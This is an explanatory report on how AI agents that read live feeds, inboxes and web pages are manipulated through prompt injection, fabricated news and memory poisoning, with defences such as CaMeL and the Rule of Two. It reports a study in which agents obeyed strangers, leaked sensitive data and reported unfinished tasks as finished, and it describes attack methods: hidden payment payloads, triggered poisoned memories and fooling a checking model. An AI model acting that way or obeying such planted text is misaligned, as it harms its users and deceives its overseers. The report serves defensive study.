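# AI agents on live data streams and simulated sensors: manipulation, source reliability and oversight

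## How live data reaches an AI agent and becomes action

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take in information, choose actions and carry them out through tools. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply. A tool is any software the model can call, for example to search, make a payment, send a message or lock a gate. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's work as a loop of perception, reasoning and action that runs with little human intervention until the agent reaches its goal.

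The model's context is everything available to it when it makes a decision, including text and images. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has no other information about the world, so if the context shows a storm, the storm is real for the agent's purposes. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and decides what it may read and do.

Some agents work on fixed material, such as a contract. Others read live data streams, which are sources that keep delivering new items, such as a news feed, a weather service, an inbox or a sensor. Ordinary software has long read such streams too, but *AgileLog* (Bhat, Hong and colleagues, 2026) explains that programmers fix a traditional program's behaviour in advance, while an agent works out its steps as it goes from a goal stated in plain language. A false temperature reading can only make a thermostat switch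 the heating on or off at the wrong time, whereas an agent given the same reading can do anything its tools allow.

Untrusted input is anything an agent reads that someone other than its user or deployer could have written or altered. Nearly everything in a live stream qualifies, even items from honest and careful publishers, because the term describes who could have touched an item, not whether it is false. A simulated sensor is software that produces readings in the form a real device would give. Developers use simulated sensors for testing. Bhat and colleagues describe a related practice in which testing agents insert made-up transactions into a data stream to see whether a fraud detector catches them. Testers often want to mix made-up events into real data because this reveals problems that a wholly artificial stream misses.

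### An invented example: the outdoor venue

In this invented example, a company uses an AI agent to run an outdoor concert venue day to day. The agent reads a commercial weather feed, the local news, an inbox that anyone can write to, and a counter at the gates that reports how many people are inside. During trials before the season opens, a simulated sensor replaces the counter. The agent can close the venue, refund tickets and message visitors, and no employee checks each item of data before the agent acts on it.

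One afternoon the weather feed delivers a warning of strong gusts for the early evening. Eight steps lead from that warning to a closed gate and a log entry.

### Following one item from source to record

The source is a forecasting service that draws on weather stations. Its data can be wrong because a station breaks, a forecaster makes a mistake, or someone tampers with an instrument. More people can put false information into the venue's other feeds. A careless reporter or someone with a stolen newsroom password can publish a false news story, and anyone with an email address can send a false email.

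In transport, the warning crosses the network to the deployer's software, often through a reseller that collects data from many publishers. Any company on the route can delay, duplicate or lose the warning, and an intruder at any of them may be able to change it. An intruder can also get in with an access key. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets outside systems start its coding agent, Claude Code, by sending text to a web address. Its documentation warns that anyone who holds the access token can send text there.

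Software then parses the delivered data, splitting it into fields such as place, time and wind speed. Errors at this stage most likely come from the deployer's own programmer. If the software reads a gust of 70 kilometres an hour as 70 miles an hour, it overstates the speed by more than half. If it fills in a missing wind speed with a zero, it can record a gale as calm. Zhang and colleagues recommend using this stage to check that each field has the expected type and length, because a sentence in a yes-or-no field may be an attempt to slip instructions through.

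Next, software converts the fields into text for the model and may summarise long items. This step tends to drop qualifications. It may reduce a forecast that gave a 30 per cent chance of strong gusts, the hour of issue and the name of a station 40 kilometres away to "Strong gusts expected this evening". Whoever wrote the conversion code or chose the summarising model is responsible for that loss. An outsider can exploit the same step, for instance with an image that looks harmless to a person but contains faint text, which recognition software extracts along with the rest.

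The warning now enters the context, alongside the deployer's instructions, a dozen emails, the crowd count and any notes the agent kept from earlier days. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, treats this mixing as a structural weakness. Software joins material from different sources into one run of text, and the model has no reliable way to tell which parts carry authority. According to Zhang and colleagues, models are also more likely to follow material near the end of the context, so an email that comes last may get more weight than its sender deserves.

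Old notes deserve particular suspicion. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems whose behaviour depends on information kept from earlier sessions. It points out that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence simply because the retrieval software ranks it higher. If the venue's agent recorded in May that the weather feed "always exaggerates", it may still be discounting warnings in August because of that note. A false item that the agent saved can likewise cause harm long after it has left the feed.

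In the decision step, the model weighs the warning against everything else and picks an action. Even with perfect inputs, it can get this wrong by misreading a probability or overlooking the crowd count. Errors also build up because an agent's later conclusions are based partly on its earlier ones. Xu and colleagues describe how a small early mistake can grow over many steps into a serious failure.

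Tools then turn the decision into an action, so a mistake that would only produce bad text in a chatbot can lock a gate. In one version of this, which computer scientists have long called the confused deputy problem, someone induces a program to misuse its legitimate powers. The deployer can make it worse by granting more power than the job needs, such as letting an agent issue unlimited refunds when it should only draft messages. An action can also come back as an input. If the agent announces a closure, a local news site may repeat the announcement, and the agent may later read the article and mistake its own guess for outside confirmation.

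The last step is keeping a record. To find out later why the gate closed, an investigator needs what Ding and colleagues call provenance, which consists of an item's source, its timestamp and the transformation that produced it. For the venue, that means which feed the warning came from, when it arrived, and what the parser and the summary did to it. A deployer who stores only "venue closed, 17:42" loses all of this. Even a full log has to be read carefully. Anthropic keeps each run of a scheduled Claude Code task as a session that the user can open. According to the documentation, listing a run as a success means only that it ended without a reported failure, so the user has to read the transcript to learn whether the agent did the work.

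### How inputs arrive

An agent can poll a source, which means requesting new data from it at intervals. The agent doesn't see changes between requests, so a venue agent that polls the weather feed every fifteen minutes may act on a forecast nearly fifteen minutes out of date.

With a push, the source sends an event that starts the agent. This removes most of the delay, but it also lets anyone who can send events influence when the agent acts and what it looks at first. A high volume of events can also be a problem. Claude Code can start work when something happens in a code repository on GitHub, and Anthropic caps the number of these events per hour and drops the excess. At a venue with a similar cap on incoming messages, a few hundred complaints about parking could use up the limit and cause the one email about a cracked stage support to be dropped.

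The agent can also wake on a schedule, whether or not anything has happened. OpenClaw, a personal agent program, does this every 30 minutes by default in most configurations. This resembles polling, but the agent decides each time what needs attention instead of sending one fixed query to one source. Deployers often combine the methods. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) announced tasks that run on a schedule, on a call from another program, or in response to an event, and a single task can now use all three.

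### Why a stream is not a document

The venue also has a safety manual, which one person wrote and another approved, and its text will be the same tomorrow. By contrast, nobody at the venue vets an item in the weather feed before the agent reads it, because the item did not exist a minute earlier. The item may also call for an immediate response, since a gust warning is of little use after the gust. It may have changed or gone by the time anyone wants to check it, because publishers correct their pages, people delete posts, and new forecasts replace old ones.

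The contrast has limits. Attackers can corrupt stored documents too, and Xu and colleagues cite work in which a handful of texts planted in a reference collection biased an agent's conclusions. Streamed data can also be kept. Bhat and colleagues study shared logs, which durably store every incoming record in order so that many programs can read it. A deployer can keep what the agent saw, though this takes storage and planning, and a copy made on arrival may differ from what the source originally sent. The pressure to act fast is harder to remove, because deployers usually connect a live feed in order to act quickly.

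### Orders and misinformation

One risk in what an agent reads is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants commands in the material and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a stranger might email the venue with a hidden command to refund every ticket for Saturday, and the agent might obey as though its deployer had given the command.

An input can also mislead an agent without containing a command. Suppose instead that a local news site carries an invented report of a gas leak beside the venue. The agent reads it, applies its instructions correctly and sends everyone home. If someone planted the report for the agent to find, this is information injection, the use of false evidence rather than commands. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a study of trading agents, Wang and Saxena (2026) observe that an agent deceived this way breaks none of its own rules,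 because its instructions tell it to act on news. In their tests, fabricated news changed the agents' decisions far more often than planted commands did.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure may do nothing for the other. When an outside program starts a Claude Code task, Anthropic's software labels the incoming text as untrusted data and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it unless the task's own saved prompt says to. This is a sensible defense against commands, but it does little against a false news report of a gas leak, because the agent can refuse any commands in the report and still believe the leak is real.

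A broken wind gauge, a stale forecast or a simulated crowd count that someone forgot to disconnect after the trials can misinform the agent as effectively as an attacker can. A single message can also both misinform the agent and give it a command, using a false emergency to make the command look reasonable.

### Trading agents in 2026

Some retail brokers already support agents of this kind. In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a dedicated account through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside data and tools. These agents can read the account's balances, positions and order history, and can buy and sell shares on their own, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. Other firms, including eToro, Public and Coinbase, also let customers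 connect agents.

On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents inside its own app, along with optional data subscriptions. One provides weather forecasts for spotting supply problems, another tracks discussion of shares on social media, and a third, promised for later, will provide satellite images. If a customer subscribes to the social media feed, their agent trades partly on a company's summary of strangers' posts.

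The broker Robinhood says over 150,000 customers have opened accounts for agents. This figure is more reliable than two that Roberts (2026) gave in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. Roberts wrote that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but the company said the agents would be available "soon" to eligible customers in the United States. Roberts also wrote that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. Robinhood says agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, and some of those tools read data, so the number of trades is probably much smaller.

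By default, customers using the in-app agents approve each trade before it goes through, but they can switch this setting off. Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, lists continuous and scheduled trading as still to come.

### Who gains the speed and who bears the errors

The venue's owner gains speed and saves on wages. But if the agent closes the gates over a false report, visitors lose their evening and the food sellers outside lose a night's income. If it keeps the gates open because the data wrongly show calm weather, the visitors are caught in the storm. The ethical question is whether a deployer may benefit from acting on unchecked information when much of the harm from errors falls on people who did not agree to this and may not know that an agent is involved.

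Speed can also help those people. Closing a venue ten minutes before a real storm protects its visitors, and an employee who reads every item first may read the important one too late. The case against the owner therefore has to be that the owner chose the balance between speed and checking while the visitors bear the consequences, not simply that the agent sometimes errs.

In the brokerage case, the customer deploys the agent and is the first to lose money. Robinhood warns in its terms that agents may "act on incomplete or outdated information" and that the customer assumes all risk for the orders they place. The company also says it does not supervise or audit agents that customers bring from elsewhere. Other investors may be affected too. Roberts raises the possibility, so far hypothetical, that many agents could move into or out of the same asset together and unsettle the market for everyone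 else. The venue's visitors are in a weaker position than Robinhood's customers, who could read the terms and leave an approval setting on. If the owner had a person approve each closure and refund, some of the burden would move back to the owner, but so would some of the delay the agent was meant to remove.

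## Commands hidden in web pages, messages and feeds

A stranger can give orders to the venue's agent by email because the model receives everything in its context as one run of text. It processes that text as short fragments called tokens and predicts the next one. The model has learned in training what instructions usually look like and where they usually appear, but nothing in the calculation itself separates the deployer's tokens from the stranger's, so the model can follow an email that reads like an instruction.

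In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into an ordinary field on a web page, and badly written software runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this by separating the query from the data, so that the database never runs the data as a command. David C argues that this separation isn't possible in a language model, which has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can mark the data as data or train the model to favour instructions over it, but neither method creates that separation. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises deployers to limit the damage a manipulated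 agent can do.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can inject commands without talking to the model, by placing them in material the model will later retrieve. The method worked against Microsoft's Bing chatbot and against test applications the researchers had built.

David C's argument applies to language models as companies now build them, and it allows that attacks could become rarer. Developers of the affected products have reached a similar view. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection requires continuing work rather than a one-time fix.

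### What people have planted on the open web

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for planted commands in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. Software looked for typical phrases, Google's Gemini model judged the intent behind each match, and people reviewed the results. Most matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the phrases attackers use. The rest included pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, notices meant to keep agents away, and a small number of commands to steal data or delete files.

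Google reported that malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but gave no absolute numbers. It described most of the attempts as crude experiments or pranks by individual site owners, but expects their scale and skill to grow.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted planted commands of every kind, not only malicious ones. They searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases typical of such commands and found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers sorted the matches, partly by grouping near-identical ones, and confirmed 12,075 of them on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. The true figure is probably higher, since the search could miss commands in other languages, in images or in unusual wording.

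Site operators had planted about four-fifths of the commands, while less than 2 per cent came from comments and other user contributions. The researchers then added 3,312 cases from two services that index internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387. More than half of these were instructions for the model to produce rubbish, such as random numbers, and only 13 were attempts to extract secrets. An ordinary visitor to the page would not have seen 87 per cent of them, many because they were in headers, which a server sends ahead of a page and a browser does not display.

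A few of these commands involve money. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, 2026) describes ten planted texts that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites, but reports no victims. One text gave step-by-step instructions for a $5,000 PayPal transfer to any agent able to pay. Another used a page's metadata, the descriptive information that search engines read, to steer agents towards a donation link.

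A second security company, Zscaler, described a more elaborate scheme in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026). A fraudster set up a site that looked like documentation for programming software and filled it with keywords to rank high in searches. Hidden text told visiting agents that they could clear an error by buying a three-dollar licence. Zscaler found ten code repositories that linked to similar sites. The fraudster's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site asked for, so they probably came from something else.

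Researchers disagree about how organised this activity is. Sewani suspects shared tools, because the same wording appears on unrelated sites. Khodayari and colleagues found even more reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95 per cent of their cases, but no proof of coordination. People may be copying a phrase they have read about. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

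These counts don't measure how many agents obeyed. A command can sit on a page for years without any agent reading it, or thousands of agents can read it and ignore it. The archive also leaves out most of what an agent on a live stream receives. Common Crawl holds mainly static pages and no private inboxes, and it skips sites that require a login, which excludes most social media. One page in 124,000 is therefore a poor guide to how many hostile emails the venue's agent will receive on a Saturday.

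### Six kinds of trap

*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets out to classify every way someone could build a web page or other digital resource to misdirect an agent. It sorts the traps by the part of the agent's work each one attacks.

| Trap | What it attacks | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Hides commands where software reads and people do not look, such as page code, image data or formatting marks |
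| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Tilts the agent's conclusions through loaded wording or misleading framing, without an open command |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Plants material in the agent's notes, its reference collection or the examples it learns from |
| Behavioural control | Action | Commands the agent to do something specific, such as sending private data to an outsider |
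| Systemic | Groups of agents | Exploits the way many similar agents respond to the same signal, or splits a command into harmless-looking pieces that the agents reassemble |
| Human-in-the-loop | The supervisor | Uses the agent to exploit the biases of the person overseeing it |

The categories overlap. One email to the venue could hide its text from human readers (content injection), order a refund (behavioural control) and ask the agent to remember the sender as a trusted partner (cognitive state). Franklin and colleagues accept this, but their scheme is still useful because it shows how many attacks don't fit the standard picture of a hidden command. A page full of phrases like "the industry-standard solution" contains no commands, but it can shift what a model writes when someone asks it to compare products. Some traps target the safeguards. An attacker may present a harmful request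 as a security exercise so that a second model, which checks the first one's work, lets it pass.

One entry, which the paper calls persona hyperstition, barely needs an attacker. People describe a model's personality online, the model encounters those descriptions through search or later training, and it begins to fit them. The paper suggests that this was "arguably" at play when xAI's chatbot Grok adopted a strange identity in July 2025, but that is a guess about one event rather than an experimental finding.

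There is least evidence for systemic and human-in-the-loop traps, the last two rows of the table. The Decoder quotes Franklin as writing on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. But the paper describes these two as a more theoretical threat, expected to emerge once agents trade and coordinate in large numbers. Roberts's imagined rush of trading agents into one asset would be a systemic trap if somebody set it off on purpose.

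### Strangers' messages and planted memories

Attackers often do not need to hide commands sent to an agent's inbox, because people normally write to the agent to ask for things. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) studied agents in a live laboratory environment with email accounts, lasting memory, and access to files and the chat service Discord. Over two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents, some in good faith and some trying to misuse them. In the eleven cases the study describes, agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, and sometimes reported unfinished tasks as finished.

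This was an exploratory study, and a collection of cases cannot show how often such failures happen, but it does show that an agent can fail without any technical trick. The venue's agent has to handle some instructions from strangers, because an email such as "please refund my ticket, I have broken my leg" is a proper request. Ignoring every request in its inbox would be safe but would make the agent useless. It needs to know which requests a member of the public may make and which only the owner may make, and the text of an email is weak evidence of who wrote it.

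Strangers can also plant false or harmful notes in the memory an agent keeps between sessions, an attack called memory poisoning. Such a note may look harmless until a later task brings it up. Suppose a supplier's email to the venue in May mentions that a certain address "handles all refund approvals", and the agent saves this as background. In August a refund request arrives from that address, and the agent's own note makes it look properly authorised. Someone reviewing only the August emails would find nothing wrong.

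The attacker doesn't need direct access to the agent's memory store. Franklin and colleagues cite experiments in which a series of ordinary-looking exchanges planted harmful records and steered an agent's later answers. In other experiments they cite, attackers tied poisoned notes to a trigger, a phrase that makes the agent retrieve them. These attacks worked more than 80 per cent of the time and left the agent's behaviour otherwise almost unchanged, so routine testing would be unlikely to reveal them. A deployer can make such notes easier to catch by storing each one with its source, in the way Ding and colleagues recommend for provenance generally. For example, a note that an unknown sender wrote that an address approves refunds is much less dangerous than one that records the claim as fact.

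### How often agents obey

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the commands they had found. They gave each page to 13 models in four formats, asked for a summary, and checked by hand whether the model followed the planted command instead. Models followed the command in 3.9 per cent of runs when software had stripped the page to plain text, and in 1.1 per cent when they received the page's underlying code, which shows that the text is hidden. Small models given plain text followed it most often, in 8 per cent of runs. The closed-source models, such as OpenAI's GPT family, followed it in 0.6 per cent of runs across all formats.

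The result matters for live data because every item is converted before it reaches an agent. Developers strip pages to plain text because it is shorter and cheaper to process, but this removes the signs that someone hid a sentence. Passing on the server's full response instead cut obedience to hidden commands to 0.2 per cent, but a quarter of the runs failed altogether, mostly because the material was too long for the model.

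Stripping away the code may matter less when the planted text is visible. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested agents on copies of six well-known sites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn, with commands placed in reviews, comments and profiles that any user can edit. The form in which agents observed the page made very little difference. A likely reason is that a visible review isn't hidden in the code, so its position there doesn't reveal that it was planted.

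Other tests have produced far higher rates. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* reports a Forcepoint laboratory test in which hidden text took over an email summariser every time, though it had no safeguards. Franklin and colleagues cite a test on phones in which fake notifications misled agents in up to 93 per cent of trials. They also cite a test in which simple planted messages got agents to email out bank customers' details in about 20 per cent of trials.

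Much of the variation in these figures comes from how each study defines success. In WASP, a test of web agents, planted text partly diverted agents in up to 86 per cent of scenarios, but agents completed the attacker's goal far less often. The attacks also differ, because laboratory researchers write commands to suit the agent and the task, whereas Khodayari and colleagues used commands as they found them on the web, many of them pranks. Their low figures are therefore a better guide to today's web than to what a determined attacker could achieve.

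Zscaler's test comes closest to a real attack on current models. The company built an agent that could browse and make payments with no spending limit, then sent it to the fake documentation site with each of 26 models. Four paid: two older Llama models from Meta, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler reports only whether each model paid, not how often it paid over repeated attempts, so a model that refused once might pay on a later attempt.

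Repetition matters a lot on a live stream because the sender can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 0.6 per cent per attempt, a hundred emails would give an attacker a 45 per cent chance. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one wording will tend to resist it again. But an attacker who varies the wording and learns from each failure should do better than the formula predicts.

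A model can spot a planted command and still follow it. Closed-source models pointed out the planted command in about a quarter of Khodayari and colleagues' runs. In six runs, a model warned about the command and then followed it, in one case by switching to German as instructed.

### Keeping orders apart from data

The simplest defence is a filter that blocks suspicious phrases. David C warns against relying on one, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. Khodayari and colleagues are more hopeful about filtering the commands now in circulation, because so many come from the same few templates. They can both be right, since a filter would remove most of today's pranks with little effort but would hardly hinder someone targeting the venue in particular.

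A second approach is to teach the model whom to obey. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which the model learns to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above anything that arrives through a tool. Developers often also mark outside text, as Anthropic's software does when it labels text that outside programs send to Claude Code. This approach barely slows the agent and removes none of its abilities. But it relies on the model's judgement, which can be wrong. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to twelve published defences, several of them based on training or marking, and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. The reported attack success rates for most of the twelve had originally been near zero.

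For this reason David C puts more weight on safeguards outside the model, which work even when the model is fooled. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google and ETH Zurich, describes one of the first, a design called CaMeL. It fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. Suppose the venue's manager asks the agent to send Saturday's wind forecast to the company that builds the stage. One model, which sees only this request, writes a short program that fetches the forecast, looks up the company's address and sends the message. A second model, which has no tools, reads the forecast and picks out the wind speed. If the forecast contains a hidden order to refund all tickets, the agent cannot carry it out, because the program has no refund step and the second model cannot add one.

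The plan alone doesn't protect the values that fill it. Someone who tampered with the address book could have the message sent to the wrong person without adding any step. CaMeL therefore also tracks tainted data. The software running the program labels each value with where it came from and who may see it, and the label carries over to anything computed from that value. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against rules the deployer has written, such as a ban on sending customer records to an address taken from an email.

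In the standard AgentDojo test, the agent with CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantees in place, against 84 per cent for an agent with no defence. The loss is modest, but someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and the software has to stop and ask the user whenever the rules can't decide a case. People who receive many such requests may start to approve them without reading them.

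Live streams pose a harder problem for this design. Anyone can list the steps of "send the forecast" in advance, but if the task is "watch the inbox and deal with whatever comes in", the right next step depends on what a stranger has written. The deployer can write a fixed plan for each kind of message, such as a lost-property plan and a refund plan with a limit of one ticket, and let the untrusted text determine only which plan the agent follows. This keeps a stranger's influence within bounds the deployer has set, but it also gives up much of the flexibility that led the deployer to use an agent.

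David C recommends a simpler rule, which came out of an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its powers should drop to those that person would have. A member of the public can't close the venue, so the agent can't close it while reading the public's emails. The rule is easy to explain to a manager but difficult to apply when one decision draws on many sources. An agent with a weather warning, the crowd count and twelve emails in its context would drop to the powers of the least trusted source.

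Under Meta's version, the "Agents Rule of Two" (2025), an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it reads untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If the job requires all three, a person should supervise the agent, or another reliable check should approve its actions. The most feared attack, in which planted text makes an agent collect private data and send it out, requires all three properties.

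The venue's agent has all of these properties, since it reads strangers' emails, holds ticket-buyers' details and can issue refunds. Its owner could split the work between two agents. One would read the inbox and pass on a form with a few fixed fields, and the other would handle refunds without seeing the emails. The owner would then have to run a second system, and the form would not fit every email. Some pairs of properties are also unsafe. An agent that reads untrusted input and controls the gates can lock the gates on a stranger's orders, even if it holds no private data. The rule works best against theft, so a deployer who worries more about physical harm should ask what the agent could do to people with each pair.

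None of these defences stops information injection, because a false statement need not contain a command for them to block. If a tampered forecast gives a wind speed of 20 kilometres an hour for an evening when gales are due, CaMeL will label the number correctly, follow the plan exactly and report calm weather to the stage company.

Research material can mislead agents in the same way. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) planted fake scientific papers that cited one another, so that an agent following the references would go round in circles. The fake papers drew in GPT-4o in 93 per cent of runs and Claude 3.5 in 24 per cent, and wasted much of the agents' budgets. Both models are now old. Llama 3 was drawn in in under 6 per cent of runs, but mainly because it hardly used its search tools. When it used them properly, it was about as easy to mislead as the others.

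Zscaler's second case suggests that comparison with a genuine source might protect models where separating commands from data cannot. A fraudulent site posed as DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and hidden text told models to treat it as the official address. Out of 26 models, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it was presented among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. None accepted it when Zscaler also supplied the real site.

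### Who may address someone else's agent

Much of the planted text on the web comes from people protecting something of their own. Khodayari and colleagues counted 4,093 cases that aimed to keep personal information or copyrighted work out of AI systems. Another 3,096 tried to detect whether a visitor was a machine, typically by asking any AI to include a certain word in its reply. Google found site owners who asked AI tools to add useful context to their summaries, and one who sent agents to an endless page of text, presumably to waste their time.

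Observers don't always agree on which of these are attacks. One of Sewani's ten cases is a hidden paragraph that asks AI systems to credit a named writer and mention his consulting work in their summaries. Another states that the copyright owner has forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page. Sewani classes both as malicious, but they may well be the site owners' own notices. One asks the AI to write a poem about corn instead, so it may well be a joke.

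Security staff have a more forceful version called a "context bomb", which is text left where an attacking agent will read it, so that the agent stops or wastes its effort. *AgentLSD* (2026) offers a way to measure how well such traps work by giving AI agents the same security challenge with and without a trap. The route to the solution stays the same, so any change in the agent's behaviour must come from the trap. The framework includes 14 traps, some in visible text and others in comments and metadata.

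Site owners have some right to address the machines that visit their sites, and have done so for decades through robots.txt, a file they use to ask automated visitors to stay out of parts of a site. Whoever sends an agent to someone's page can hardly object to finding a notice there. The argument is strongest when the notice is a request about the owner's own material, such as "Please don't reproduce this article", which the agent can weigh and report to its user. It gets weaker as the notice interferes with the user's affairs. An instruction to recommend the site's products, or to claim that no other source is reliable, uses the agent against its user, who never sees the instruction.

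Secrecy also matters, although hidden text is not wrong in itself. Few people ever open a robots.txt file, for example. One test is whether the site owner would mind if the agent's user read the text. The owner wouldn't mind the user reading a copyright notice, but would usually mind them reading a hidden sales pitch, because it only works on readers who do not know it is there.

Context bombs are easier to justify, since an intruder has no right to accurate information. But the defender can't be sure whose agent is reading them. It may belong to a researcher who has permission to test the site, or an attacker may have hijacked it from an innocent company. A trap that wastes the agent's time would do little harm to an innocent owner, but one that instructs it to delete its owner's files could ruin them. Defenders should therefore use only traps whose effects they would accept on a mistaken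 target.

Commands planted in good faith also have a practical weakness. The bot checks, the context bombs and many of the copyright notices only work on agents that obey strangers, and such agents will also obey thieves. As developers get better at keeping instructions apart from data, the well-meant commands will stop working along with the malicious ones. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call for a non-adversarial channel where publishers can state their terms in a machine-readable and enforceable form. The existing standard for robots.txt dates from 2022, and they doubt it is enough to govern what agents do with a page once they have it.

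## Fabricated news that an agent takes as evidence

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency, and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* reports that the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell 143 points, about 1 per cent, in two minutes. The agency announced that the report was false, and the index had recovered its losses ten minutes after the tweet. KQED (2013) cited a Reuters estimate that the fall briefly took $136.5 billion off the S&P 500, a broader index. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility for the hack, and the US Justice Department later charged members of the group over it.

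Many trading programs of the time counted positive and negative words, and could easily detect "explosions" next to "White House". But traders disagreed about whether programs or people sold first. Joe Saluzzi, a critic of high-speed trading, told reporters that the programs may have sold in response to the tweet itself. In *Tweet Retreat*, Gandel (2013) reported that Eric Hunsader of the research firm Nanex thought people had started the selling and programs had followed the falling prices, because the first high-speed trades came 15 seconds after the tweet and most programs react within milliseconds.

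On either account, nothing malfunctioned. Privacy International's *False tweet sparks market crash via automated trading* notes that the trading algorithms did what their designers intended. An agent under information injection also works as intended, as the venue's agent does when it sends everyone home because of the invented gas leak.

Wang and Saxena assume an attacker who can only post text where the agent's news software will read it. The attacker doesn't know which model the agent uses or what its instructions say, and doesn't need to. A false report that police have arrested a company's chief executive can have the same wording as a true one, so reading it more carefully will not show whether it is true. In 2013 a trader could still pause and look for the story at another agency, but an agent that trades without approval will pause only if its deployer has built in that step.

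### Testing a trading agent

Wang and Saxena's October 2026 study used a deliberately simple agent, with about 130 lines of code around one call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each decision, the agent receives prices and technical indicators for one stock, its current holding, its available cash and a block of news. Its instructions are to follow price trends. It replies with buy, sell or hold and a number of shares.

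The researchers first recorded what the agent decided without interference. They then added a false item to the news and asked again, ten times for each combination of text and stock in the main test. An attack succeeded in a run if the action or the number of shares differed from the undisturbed decision:

attack success rate = runs in which the decision changed ÷ all runs

Any change in the decision counts, even one an attacker would not want. Because language models can vary their answers by chance, the researchers also repeated the undisturbed decision 150 times, and it never changed.

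The whole study covers 15 US stocks and about 10,000 decisions. Its main test compares five ways of misinforming the agent with planted commands.

| Technique | What the planted text does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fact poisoning | Reports one concrete event, such as an arrest | 79.1% |
| Structured signals | Shows invented readings of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Coordinated sources | Claims that several sources independently reached one conclusion | 61.6% |
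| Selective evidence | Picks out a few indicators and tells the agent to decide on those alone | 52.5% |
| Sentiment | Says that opinion has turned, without giving facts | 50.7% |
| Planted commands | Tries to override the agent's role, rules or instructions | 13.8% |

Together, the five techniques succeeded in 62 per cent of runs, compared with 14 per cent for commands. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of false news. A quarter of the commands tried to misuse tools, which this agent did not have, so they could not work as intended. Without them, the figure for commands rises to 16 per cent. Selective evidence is also partly a command, since it tells the agent what to ignore. But fact poisoning, the most successful technique, contains no command.

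Two texts of about 30 words changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. One said that the chief executive had been arrested overnight, and the other said that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. The sample is small, and the researchers calculate that the true rate could be as low as 78 per cent.

A separate test of 990 runs compared seven kinds of event. False regulatory and legal news changed 67 per cent of decisions, and false news about company leadership and insider dealing changed 64 per cent. The figures for mergers and other corporate actions, unusual market activity, economic data and earnings were between 58 and 46 per cent, and vague stories about a stock's momentum changed 26 per cent. The kind of event is only a rough guide to the effect, though. Among the regulatory stories, a rumour about export controls changed 87 per cent of decisions,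 while a report of an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, changed only 29 per cent.

When a false event changed the agent's decision, the agent took the action the attacker would have intended in 87 per cent of cases. In most of the other cases, it cancelled a purchase but did not sell.

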